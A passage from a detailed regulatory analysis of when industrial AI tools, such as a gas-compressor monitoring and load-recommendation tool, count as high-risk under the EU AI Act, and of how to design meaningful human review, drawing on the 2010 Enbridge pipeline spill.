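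In industrial plants, software that adjusts the air supply to a furnace closely resembles the combustion optimiser. Software that moves batches to hours when electricity is cheap usually resembles the scheduler, but not if waiting makes the material unstable.

The Commission's condition about the appliance's design suggests that the answer could change if a separate device cut off the gas whenever combustion became unsafe, although the draft does not address that case. The draft's other examples of tools that qualify solely because of the effects of their failure are a lift-door controller, a lane-assistance system and a system that targets crop spraying. Like the combustion optimiser, they all influence equipment directly. The Commission gives no example of a purely advisory tool in this group, so it is unclear how much difference a human decision makes.

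### When predictive maintenance becomes a safety function

The Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts "whose failure may lead to harm to people or property". DIHK replies that many predictive maintenance tools aim mainly at efficiency, reliability and planning, and that the draft does not make clear where operational support ends and safety begins. It wants such tools to stay outside the high-risk class, as a rule, as long as people meaningfully oversee them. Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation* reports that an earlier consultation included the question of whether the definition should cover AI for maintenance monitoring.

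Part of the difficulty is that the Commission's example mixes the two tests. Whether a tool has a safety function depends on what its provider intends, but the example is about what happens when the monitored part breaks. A supplier may sell bearing monitoring purely to save money on spare parts, even though a broken bearing could throw metal across the room. Under the amended definition, the danger from the bearing does not by itself give the tool a safety function. The tool can still be a safety component, but only if its own failure would be dangerous.

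The reference to property, by contrast, could widen the definition. If preventing damage to property is a safety function, nearly every maintenance tool has one, since plant companies buy them to prevent breakdowns. Recital 7 supports a narrower reading, because the amendment's stated aim was to keep the high-risk class from growing beyond what the risk justifies, but the text of Article 3(14) does not exclude the wider one. The final guidelines could usefully settle this point.

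The effect of a tool's failure is also hard to judge. A maintenance tool often fails by raising no alert, and the bearing wears out as it would have without the tool. The missed alert adds no hazard if the plant company still inspects the bearing every twelve weeks, but if the company has stopped those inspections because it trusts the tool, a worn bearing that a fitter would have found keeps running. Since the Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, the most defensible dividing line is whether the tool replaces an inspection that protected people. The draft also counts a product that remains in an unsafe state, and an inspector could use that phrase against a tool that only supplements inspections.

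The provider can influence the tool's classification by stating in the manual that the tool does not replace scheduled inspections. That makes the tool harder to sell, because part of the saving comes from doing fewer inspections. Ahmadi and Haas, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to settle early whether a borderline tool provides assistance or safety-critical control, since the classification affects both market access and liability risk.

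### Which products need third-party assessment

Many regulated products are simple enough for the manufacturer to assess alone, and a safety component for one of these is not high-risk under Article 6(1). Some laws, including the machinery rules, let manufacturers of certain products avoid third-party assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards that cover the legal requirements. The European Commission counts these products as needing third-party assessment even when the manufacturer takes this option, reasoning that lawmakers have singled them out for extra scrutiny.

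*Artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, calls this interpretation expansive and warns that it may make substantially more systems high-risk than a straightforward reading of the Act suggests. But recital 20 of the amending regulation gives the Commission some support, because it allows manufacturers to keep the standards-based option for products that contain high-risk AI. That would make little sense if having the option meant that the AI was not high-risk.

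Under the laws where the AI Act applies in full, a manufacturer can use the option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Few exist so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

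Radio equipment is on the Annex I list, but under Article 6(1c), also new, an assessment required by law solely because of radio spectrum or harmless electromagnetic interference no longer counts towards classifying a product as high-risk. This helps makers of wireless vibration sensors.

### The Machinery Regulation

The main product law for rotating equipment, robots and production lines will be the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. It will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

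The European Commission notes that the new law's definition of machinery-related products includes certain software, so a program that a supplier sells on its own can be a regulated product. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that a notified body must always assess. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

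A tool with a safety function fits that description well if it keeps retraining itself on the plant's data. The fit is more doubtful if its developers train the model once and then freeze it, since its behaviour does not evolve after sale. An efficiency tool with no safety function does not fit the description, however often it retrains.

IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that in November 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation opposed a proposal to postpone third-party assessment of these systems, arguing that notified bodies were crucial to the safe operation of such machines.

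In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act to move machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's own high-risk requirements apply to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by the laws in Section B, the Act provides little more than the classification, and the sector's own law supplies the requirements. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

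Providers still classify AI for machinery under Article 6(1), using the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower because it excludes parts that a machine needs to function. VDMA asked lawmakers to add the same exclusion to the AI Act, but they did not. A component that machinery engineers have never regarded as a safety component can therefore count as one under the AI Act.

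### The compressor tool in two versions

In the gas storage example, the supplier's manual lists the tool's purposes as efficient running and maintenance planning. Neither is a safety function, unless the wide reading of "property" prevails. The exemption for optimisation and assistance is available as long as nobody uses the tool for safety decisions.

The supplier then has to consider the effects of the tool's errors. If the tool misses a failing bearing, vibration rises until the separate shutdown device stops the compressor. If it recommends too low a load and the compressor goes into surge, the shaking should trigger the same device. The supplier should confirm with the storage company that the device works independently of the tool and trips early enough to protect people. If so, it has a good case that an error would cost money without endangering anyone. Some doubt remains because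 the draft does not confirm that a protection layer counts.

The same software would become a safety component if the supplier's brochure said it would warn staff of bearing failures before gas can escape and injure them, because its stated purpose would then be a safety function. If the supplier also said in the manual that sites may raise the vibration limit on the shutdown device because the tool will warn them earlier, the tool would also qualify through the effects of its failure, since a missed fault would let the compressor run for longer in a dangerous condition.

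Whether this second version is high-risk depends on the product law. A gas compressor may fall under the rules on machinery, pressure equipment and explosive atmospheres. If the pressure or explosion rules require a third-party assessment, the tool is high-risk as a safety component of that equipment. The machinery rules do not list ordinary compressors among the products that need special assessment, but they may cover the tool itself as a self-evolving safety component that the supplier sells separately. If only those rules matter, a frozen version might therefore not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even though it is a safety component. The storage company should ask the compressor's manufacturer which laws apply and whether any of them requires a notified body.

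### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Article 6(1). The EU set these later dates in the 2026 amendment, partly because the standards were late.

Older tools may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, one lawful sale before that date also covers later copies of the same type and model. A supplier that sells its first copy in June 2028 can therefore still sell the unchanged tool in 2030 without the Act applying to it.

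Machine-learning tools usually change over time, but the amending regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new plant data is a significant change to its design. DIHK complains that the transitional rule is uncertain for tools that adapt after sale. A plant company that buys such a tool after August 2028 should ask when the supplier first sold that product and get a list of the design changes since then.

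## Whether human review changes the classification

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, human review does not keep an advisory tool out of the high-risk class for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 70, the only test is whether the tool's intended purpose includes a listed use. A person who checks the output doesn't alter that purpose, so the check "has no effect on the classification". This applies even if the tool cannot change anything in a plant until a person agrees.

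The Act's human oversight requirements apply after a tool is classified as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the plant company to assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under paragraph 71, a provider can cite human involvement as evidence that its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which is a ground for the Article 6(3) exemption. But it cannot obtain the exemption for a tool "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

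Both paragraphs concern only the listed uses. Under the product-safety route, a tool sold to warn of gas leaks has a safety function regardless of who reads the warning. The draft does not specify how much weight human review carries under that route in assessing whether the tool's failure would be dangerous.

### The four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption

The exemption covers tools that have a listed use but do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider assesses its own tool, which needs to meet only one of four conditions. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people. The exemption does not apply on the product-safety route, so a safety component of pressure equipment cannot qualify for it.

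One condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents, converting their format or finding duplicates. Software that turns a gas company's handwritten inspection reports into searchable records would probably qualify. It would not qualify if it also ranked the reports by urgency, because the Commission regards scoring and ranking as judgements about the content.

Another condition covers tools that improve the result of a completed human activity. For example, software improves a planner's finished maintenance schedule when it flags that two jobs need the same crane. Software that replaces the schedule with a substantially different one falls outside the condition, even if the new schedule is better.

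Tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, can also qualify. A company might use one to check a year of decisions to keep vibrating machines running and find where one shift departed from usual practice. The condition for these tools is the only one that mentions human review. The tool must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean a meaningful and comprehensive look at the tool's findings together with everything the original assessor considered. An ordinary anomaly detector doesn't meet this condition because it looks for deviations in a machine's behaviour, not in people's decisions.

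Suppliers of advisory tools are most likely to try to rely on the last condition, which covers preparatory tasks such as indexing, searching and linking records. Under paragraph 108 of the draft, an output that informs a person's assessment counts as preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information. If the tool produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission considers its role decisive.

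A preparatory tool for the compressor might respond to rising vibration by fetching the manufacturer's surge curve, the last three inspection reports and the site procedure. The tool in the example instead makes a specific recommendation, to cut the load from 90 to 70 percent. The supplier couldn't make the tool preparatory by hiding the recommendation and displaying a bearing-health score of 42 out of 100, because the score evaluates that particular bearing.

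The Commission's conclusion is easier to defend than its use of "decisive", which is a strong word for advice that an engineer can reject. An engineer with a handheld vibration meter and an hour to spare may give the tool's figure little weight. But the provider has to classify the tool before it knows who will review the output or how much time they will have, and a proposed load of 70 percent clearly affects which options the engineer considers.

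### Limits on the exemption

A tool that profiles people can never use the exemption. A tool that only monitors bearings does not profile anyone, but review software often records who accepted which recommendation. If an AI system used those records to score individual engineers, it could be profiling them, and Annex III separately lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A plant company that tests its reviewers this way could therefore create a second high-risk system.

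A supplier also cannot avoid classification by dividing a tool into modules. One module might clean the vibration data, a second estimate wear and a third recommend a load. The European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision within a listed use, and it applies the same approach to linked AI agents.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before sale and register the tool in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration in 2026 but kept the requirement because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The Commission encourages buyers to look the tool up. Authorities can reassess the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

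In critical infrastructure, the exemption will rarely matter. A tool has a listed use there only if it is a safety component, and a safety component is unlikely to perform only a preparatory task. The Commission gives the example of a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and says that none of the exceptions applies to it. A supplier of industrial tools therefore has a better chance of showing that its tool is not a safety component than of qualifying for the exemption. If it shows this, the tool has no listed use, and the supplier doesn't have to register it as an exempted tool.

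### Which plants count as critical infrastructure

The Annex III entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list chemical works or ordinary factories. The European Commission excludes oil refineries and oil pipelines from the gas category, and hydrogen from the electricity category. Safety components in nuclear energy production are also excluded, although the electrical parts of a nuclear power station could be covered. Companies in the excluded industries still have to consider the product-safety route.

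Even within the listed sectors, the Commission would count a tool as high-risk only if a designated critical entity uses it. Under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, each member state identifies the organisations whose services are essential. These can include gas storage operators.

The same tool, sold to two storage companies with identical compressors, could be high-risk at one and not at the other if the government has designated only one of them. This is awkward for suppliers, because a customer may not want to disclose its designation. One paragraph of the draft refers to tools "used by" a designated entity, while the paragraphs on individual sectors refer to tools intended for such an entity's use. The difference matters to a supplier that doesn't know which of its customers are designated.

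The Commission answers that a supplier can choose to meet the high-risk requirements regardless, and that a designated customer can demand compliance in its tender without explaining why. Other companies might make the same demand for reasons of liability or corporate governance, so the demand need not reveal the customer's status. This works for a supplier willing to bear the cost for all its customers, but it doesn't help one that sold an ordinary tool to a company that a government designated a year later, a case the draft does not address.

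### Direct protection and backup systems

For infrastructure, the European Commission asks whether the tool directly protects the physical integrity of the installation, and so prevents physical harm to people or damage to property. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise do not meet this test. But as on the product-safety route, monitoring for danger and detecting the need for essential maintenance count as protective functions, even if a person makes every decision.

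Paragraph 186 adds that the assessment should account for any redundant or backup system that could prevent the harm. For infrastructure, this fills the gap that the chapter on products leaves. The paragraph does not mention human reviewers.

The Commission's draft would treat an infrastructure tool as a safety component only if it performs one of the listed protective functions. The Act also covers tools whose failure would be dangerous, so a supplier should still apply both tests.

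According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, three provisions added in 2026, including the Article 6(1a) exclusion for optimisation tools, apply only from 2 August 2028. The rules for listed uses start eight months earlier. During those eight months, the supplier of an infrastructure tool would have to rely on the amended definition of a safety component and its preamble, because the express exclusion would not yet apply.

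### Electricity examples that point in different directions

The European Commission illustrates its approach with several tools for electricity grids. People stay in charge in at least four of the five tools below, but their classifications differ.

| Tool | What the person does | Commission's reason | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Makes the decision | The decisions concern critical functions | Yes |
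| Detects anomalies in operating data | Checks them | The tool only enriches decision-making | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | Can switch loads in response | The warning is one precaution among several | No |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | Supervises the tool | There is no direct link to harm | No |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | Not described | Other systems handle safety | No |

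Human involvement cannot explain the difference, because a person also makes the decision in the high-risk example. Timing explains it only partly. The Commission mentions that the anomalies in the second row may serve as a basis for future improvements, which suggests that the analysis is not urgent. But an outage warning is useful only during live operation, and the tool that gives it is not high-risk either.

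The importance of the decision doesn't work well as the main test for classification, because an operator who switches loads to prevent an outage is changing the distribution of load, one of the critical functions in the high-risk example. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, another of those functions.

The kind of harm may explain some of the difference. A power cut is mainly a loss of service, whereas a bad shutdown decision could wreck equipment or injure someone. In an example about traffic software, the Commission likewise distinguishes the availability of a service from the physical integrity of the infrastructure. But this distinction is hard to maintain on a power grid, because an overload can both damage a transformer and cut off a town.

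The Commission's classifications are best explained by whether anything else would reveal the danger in time. It describes the outage warning as one of a range of safety measures and "not essential for the safe operation of the system". Two road-traffic tools that it treats as high-risk fit the same explanation. One is a real-time translation tool, which is high-risk because control-centre staff and drivers need it to understand one another, although people remain in charge at both ends. The other recognises heavy objects on weak bridges. Staff could manage the bridge without this tool, but if it failed, they might not notice an impending collapse in time.

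This explanation fits the high-risk electricity example only if the operators have no other timely sign of the anomaly, which the Commission does not state. It does not fit the example of robots that patrol heating plants. The Commission excludes the robots because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene, yet its list of protective functions includes detection. The examples therefore cannot all be reconciled, and a provider should not base its classification on whichever one looks most favourable.

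In the outage example, the Commission correctly reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. But the tool can also fail by missing an outage it should have predicted, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission counts missed faults as failures. The example is convincing only if the other safety measures would catch what the tool missed.

On this explanation, a reviewer could count as a safeguard only if they have a separate source of information and enough time to use it. An operator who sees only the tool's dashboard cannot notice that the tool has missed something, but a fitter who inspects the bearing every twelve weeks might. The final guidelines would be much easier to apply if the Commission explicitly adopted this test.

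### The compressor tool at a designated storage company

Suppose the government has designated the gas storage company as a critical entity. The closest example in the draft is a tool that analyses operating data from a gas pipeline to predict maintenance needs. The European Commission puts this tool outside the high-risk class because it does not directly control safety functions and "existing safety systems remain independently operational".

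Both reasons apply to the compressor tool, because the separate shutdown device works without it. Neither depends on whether the reliability engineer reviews the recommendations, and the Commission's example doesn't mention a reviewer.

The pipeline tool only predicts maintenance, while the compressor tool also recommends a load, so the shutdown device has to protect people against surge as well as worn bearings. The device must also have its own vibration sensor, because if it shared the tool's sensor, one loose cable could disable both.

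The engineer's approval step is worth having, but it would be a poor substitute for the shutdown device. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool makes a dangerous load recommendation twice a year and the engineer stops four out of five. On average, one then gets through every two and a half years. If the device fails on one demand in a hundred, it alone would reduce dangerous events to one every 50 years. With both safeguards, the interval is 250 years if their failures are independent.

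The figures cover only wrong recommendations. If the tool misses a failing bearing, it produces no recommendation, so the engineer has nothing to reject.

The engineer's approval would not take the version that the supplier promotes as a warning against dangerous gas releases out of the high-risk category. That version has a protective purpose, and its output is still a specific recommendation, so it also fails the preparatory-task condition in Article 6(3).

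The supplier still has to check the product-safety route, whether or not the storage company is a critical entity.

### The case for exempting tools under meaningful oversight

In July 2026 DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, asked the Commission to exempt decision-support tools in general, not only predictive maintenance, as long as they are under meaningful human oversight. For infrastructure, it would reserve the high-risk class for AI that has material control over a safety-critical function.

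DIHK mainly argues that the Act's definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy, while the draft's classification of tools does not depend on autonomy. It proposes separate categories for assistive tools, statistical pattern recognition and systems that make decisions by themselves. It also argues that the high-risk label deters smaller companies from using lawful and helpful software, because they fear the paperwork and the penalties. It would limit penalties to deliberate misrepresentation, so that a company that described its system honestly would not be penalised if an authority later disagreed.

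The argument about autonomy has some force because in closed-loop mode an error can reach the equipment within seconds, whereas in advisory mode a person has a chance to stop it. If the law ignores that difference, a supplier such as the compressor tool's might remove a useful warning about dangerous vibration so that it can keep selling the tool purely for efficiency, and the site would then know less about its machine.

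Suppliers could avoid the rules by having a nominal reviewer. Any supplier can add an "accept" button and a sentence in the manual requiring an engineer to press it. The supplier does not control what happens at the customer's site, where the engineer may have ten seconds for each recommendation and no other data. An exemption for "meaningful" oversight would have to exclude this case, but DIHK does not define the term.

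The Act's duties to design a tool for effective oversight and to assign competent people to oversee it apply to high-risk tools. If oversight took a tool out of that class, those duties would no longer apply, and nothing in the Act would keep the oversight meaningful.

In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating the original Act, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, warned that developers could escape the rules if they were allowed to judge for themselves whether a listed system was high-risk. Their concern was mainly with fundamental rights rather than factories. The final Act kept self-assessment but tied it to the four conditions. In the later dispute over machinery, the European Trade Union Confederation also defended checks by independent bodies.

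DIHK's more modest proposal is stronger. It would add human oversight to the safeguards an authority considers when assessing whether a tool's failure could cause harm. The Commission already accepts backup systems as safeguards in infrastructure. It could accept a reviewer on similar terms if the supplier showed that the reviewer would detect the failure without relying on the tool. Most approval steps would not meet that standard, but a scheduled inspection by a fitter could.

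### When a plant company removes the approval step

Companies often start in advisory mode and automate later, as Google did with its cooling system. Article 25 of the Act determines when a company that changes a tool takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission lists three triggers: putting the company's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk, and changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these triggers.

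Suppose the storage company connects the compressor tool to the load controller and the engineer no longer approves each change. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. If the manual requires a person to approve every change, the company is now using the tool outside its intended purpose.

That alone does not make the company a provider. The tool also has to become high-risk, and removing an approval step does not automatically make it so, because having one cannot take a tool out of the high-risk class. The company has to repeat the analysis for the new arrangement. If the independent shutdown device still protects people when the tool sets the load automatically, the tool may well remain outside the high-risk class. If the engineer was the only safeguard against a dangerous load, an error in the tool could now endanger people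 directly, and the company could become the provider of a high-risk system.

If the tool was high-risk from the beginning, however, its provider had to meet requirements that include human oversight. Removing the approval step is likely to be a substantial modification if the change affects compliance with the oversight requirement and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. The plant company would then take over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

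Under the version of Article 25 that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, the original supplier must help the new provider, including by sharing the tool's known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. A supplier that has ruled out high-risk changes in advance has no such duty, so a plant company that automates anyway could have to document a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. A company that expects to automate within a few years should negotiate access before it signs the contract.

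None of this applies to AI covered only by the machinery rules.

Article 25 also does not cover the most common way an approval step disappears. An engineer who has accepted 200 good recommendations may begin to accept the next ones without reading them. The plant is then close to closed-loop operation, but the classification stays the same because the software, the manual and the intended purpose have not changed.

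### How other regulators treat the reviewer

Human review affects classification much more under American medical law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that advises health professionals can avoid being classed as a medical device only if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration says it expects suppliers to describe the software, including its inputs, its logic and the evidence behind it. Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet the condition, because the professional does not have enough time for the review.

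In the revised guidance, the agency also said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. By contrast, under the European Commission's paragraph 108, a specific recommendation disqualifies a tool from the preparatory condition.

The American test could help define "meaningful" oversight by what the reviewer can see and how long they have. Applied to industry, however, it would help fewer tools than DIHK might hope, because the exception doesn't cover software that analyses a signal or pattern from a signal acquisition system, such as a heart trace. A vibration reading from a compressor bearing is the industrial counterpart, so a similar rule would leave the compressor tool regulated however carefully the engineer reviewed its output.

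In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency places tools that assist people at level 1, systems that work in a team with people at level 2 and advanced automation at level 3. The level helps determine which safeguards a developer has to provide. The severity of a possible failure counts separately, so a critical function needs sound engineering even at a low level of autonomy. The compressor tool would be at level 1 because it supports a person's decision. Aviation has its own EU safety law, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 regulation amended it together with the machinery rules.

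The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out a similar scale in its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. Level 1 covers AI for optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect a plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, the AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets and carries them out. At level 3, the AI makes decisions and operates equipment under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without that oversight.

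The regulator calls these levels notional, and they do not by themselves impose legal duties, but they show how a regulator can consider both the danger and the human review. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the AI could affect safety, so a human check cannot move a safety-related tool down to level 1. Review affects a tool's level only above that boundary. If a nuclear plant used the compressor tool on a machine that does not affect safety, the tool would be at level 1 with or without the engineer's approval.

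South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas. These include energy supply, drinking water production and the safe operation of nuclear facilities. The definition does not mention human review. As in the EU, human supervision is among the duties that apply once a system has been classified.

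A Korean company could still argue that, with a capable reviewer, its tool no longer has a significant effect. It can ask the science ministry to confirm whether the tool is high-impact.

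## Setting up a review that can stop a wrong recommendation

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control room in Edmonton, Canada, where staff were finishing a planned shutdown. According to the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control room did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice in that time.

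Enbridge had leak-detection software that calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section and raised an alarm when too much was missing. It used a hydraulic model rather than machine learning, but a specialist interpreted its output, much as one would interpret an AI tool's output at a plant. Within five minutes of the rupture, the software raised the alarm for the largest category of leak. The analyst on duty attributed it to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low. The alarm then cleared by itself, as it did whenever the oil stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying.

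The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and the alarms returned within eight minutes. A second analyst gave the same explanation, so the staff kept pumping for about an hour to fill the supposed gap. Oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. On a conference call at 6:35, the analyst called the alarm false, and an on-call supervisor approved another attempt, which lasted half an hour. A regional manager had agreed to a third start by 11:17, when a worker from a local gas company phoned to report oil in a creek. The control room closed the valves within about a minute.

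The line lost 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres), and 81 percent of that came from the hour and a half of pumping during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

Enbridge agreed in 2016 to pay a civil penalty of $61 million for the Marshall spill. The penalty was part of a $177 million settlement that also covered a spill in Illinois and included at least $110 million for safety measures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States, Enbridge Reach $177 Million Settlement After 2010 Oil Spills*. The company had reportedly already spent more than $1 billion cleaning up the two spills. Insurance Journal's *Enbridge, U.S. Reach $177M Settlement Over Pipeline Spill* (2016) also mentions a separate $75 million settlement with the state of Michigan.

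At Marshall, the software was right, and a person wrongly recommended restarting with more pumping power. The case is still a good guide to designing a review, because the weaknesses that let one analyst's explanation through would also let through a plausible one from an AI tool. The settlement also includes unusually detailed rules for the control room. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) published them in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The court approved it in May 2017, according to EPA's *Seventh Modification of Consent Decree* (2023).

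### Who reviews, and with what competence

One analyst had 18 months in the job and had never operated a pipeline, while the other had 20 years' experience as an operator. Both made the same mistake, so experience alone was not enough to prevent it.

Neither analysts nor operators saw many ruptures, and operators practised responding to leaks once a year on a simulator that did not include the leak-detection alarms. Staff relied on their experience of the whole network, where column separation was the usual cause of an alarm. One analyst estimated that it accounted for three calls out of five. That experience did not fit Line 6B, where the control room had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year. None of those alarms was near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat.

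Enbridge retested its operators every three years, as regulations required, but did not retest the analysts, shift leads or supervisors who took part in the same decisions. The NTSB found that the on-call supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst. The NTSB recommended testing everyone involved in operating decisions and training control room staff as a team twice a year. Two years after the spill, PHMSA (2012), the federal pipeline regulator, still found that Enbridge's procedures did not clearly define the authority of the operator, the technical adviser and the shift lead.

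Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the plant company to assign competent people to oversee high-risk tools and to support those people. Under Article 14, the tool's design must let them understand its limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. Automation bias includes assuming that nothing is wrong because a machine shows no alarm. At Marshall, for example, the operators were reassured when the alarm cleared, although the head of the analysts' group said it was common knowledge that a shutdown clears these alarms.

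A plant company should qualify its reviewers on the failures that matter most, including some they have never encountered at work. Approving 300 correct maintenance dates shows little about how a reviewer would handle a wrong one.

### Information from outside the tool

The analysts dismissed the alarm because the software's display showed vapour in the pipe (column separation), and Enbridge's flowchart treated the software as unreliable when vapour was present. But oil escaping through a rupture also leaves a void, which the software displays the same way, so the analysts could not use the display to tell whether the pipe had ruptured.

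Other evidence could have exposed the mistake. The pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station stayed near zero however hard the operator pumped, and most of the oil was not arriving. A map of the pipeline's elevation would have shown that a vapour pocket was unlikely there. The best check was to send somebody to look. A shift lead suggested this at 10:16 a.m., but the regional manager thought it unnecessary, partly because nobody had phoned Enbridge to report a leak. Residents had been calling the emergency number about a smell since the previous evening, but nobody had passed their calls on to the company.

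Whoever sets up a review should identify an observation that would differ if the tool were wrong and make sure the reviewer can get it. Under the consent decree, the analyst checks whether the instruments and software are working. Whatever the analyst concludes, the operator and a senior technical adviser must investigate the alarm independently. None of them may clear the alarm by adjusting the software or its inputs. If the police or fire service reports a possible leak, the control room has at most ten minutes to investigate, even when the software has raised no alarm.

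The AI Act is weaker on this point because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a second source of information. Article 14 requires that reviewers can interpret a high-risk tool's output correctly, and a provider might comply by having the tool explain its output clearly. Article 26 requires the plant company to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The plant company therefore has to add a second source itself, such as a handheld meter, a second sensor or a walk to the machine.

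### Time, and what happens when it runs out

Enbridge already had a rule that could have prevented most of the spill. Operators had to shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. The company introduced the rule after another of its pipelines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991 and lost 1.7 million gallons. Control room staff had blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour.

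In 2010, the staff broke this rule in both restarts. During the first, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a known vapour gap. He or she estimated that 20 minutes would be enough, but pumping continued for an hour. An operator told investigators that the staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

The ten-minute rule was sound because it settled in advance what would happen if nobody could decide. But staff could extend the deadline by accepting the explanation they were supposed to be checking. The consent decree makes this harder. The alarm window stays on the screens of all three reviewers, and the alarm sounds again after ten minutes. If they have not ruled out a leak by then, the operator must shut the line down "without further consultation or notification".

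A deadline is only realistic if the workload allows it. Enbridge's analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 alarm calls per 12-hour shift in 2010, so a heavy load of alarms does not explain their mistake. But a reviewer who receives 60 recommendations a shift and needs ten minutes for each has ten hours of checking. The company can then employ more reviewers, stop reviewing harmless outputs or make the tool less sensitive, though sensitivity needs a lower limit. For example, the decree lets Enbridge relax its slowest leak alarm when false alarms become too frequent, but the alarm must still sound if 3 percent of the oil pumped over 24 hours is missing.

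Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the tool's autonomy and the context, but it sets no minimum review time. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time for review, though the article does not mention time.

### Authority to refuse and to shut down

Enbridge's operators had formal authority to stop a pipeline whenever they thought it unsafe. The night operator had doubts, and told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". After the second attempt, the operator told the colleague, "Something about this feels wrong." The colleague later said they had warned the shift leads and the analyst of a leak, and the analyst had dismissed the concern. The operator had three and a half years' experience and assumed the shift leads knew at least as much.

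The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, without formal authority over it. It compared this with a 1990 collision at Detroit airport. A captain who had just returned from a long absence let the first officer navigate on the ground in poor visibility, and the first officer led the aircraft onto an active runway.

Enbridge's approval rules made matters worse because they made "false" the more convenient answer for anyone trying to keep to the delivery schedule. If the analyst called an alarm valid, a restart needed permission from the on-call supervisor or regional management, but if the analyst called it false, the procedure required no approval.

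The consent decree makes it easier to stop the line than to restart it. The operator can stop the line on their own, but may restart it only after the team has found the cause of the alarm or verified that the pipe is intact. Before restarting a line that contains a vapour gap, staff must calculate how long the gap will take to fill. A shift supervisor can approve a fill time of up to 10 minutes and an on-call manager up to 30, but anything longer needs approval from a vice-president or their delegate.

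Article 14 gives the overseers of a high-risk tool the ability to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Halting an advisory tool like the one for the compressor would stop the software but leave the machine running. The plant company therefore has to give the reviewer authority over the machine separately, and should make clear that nobody will be punished for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

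### When a second person must agree

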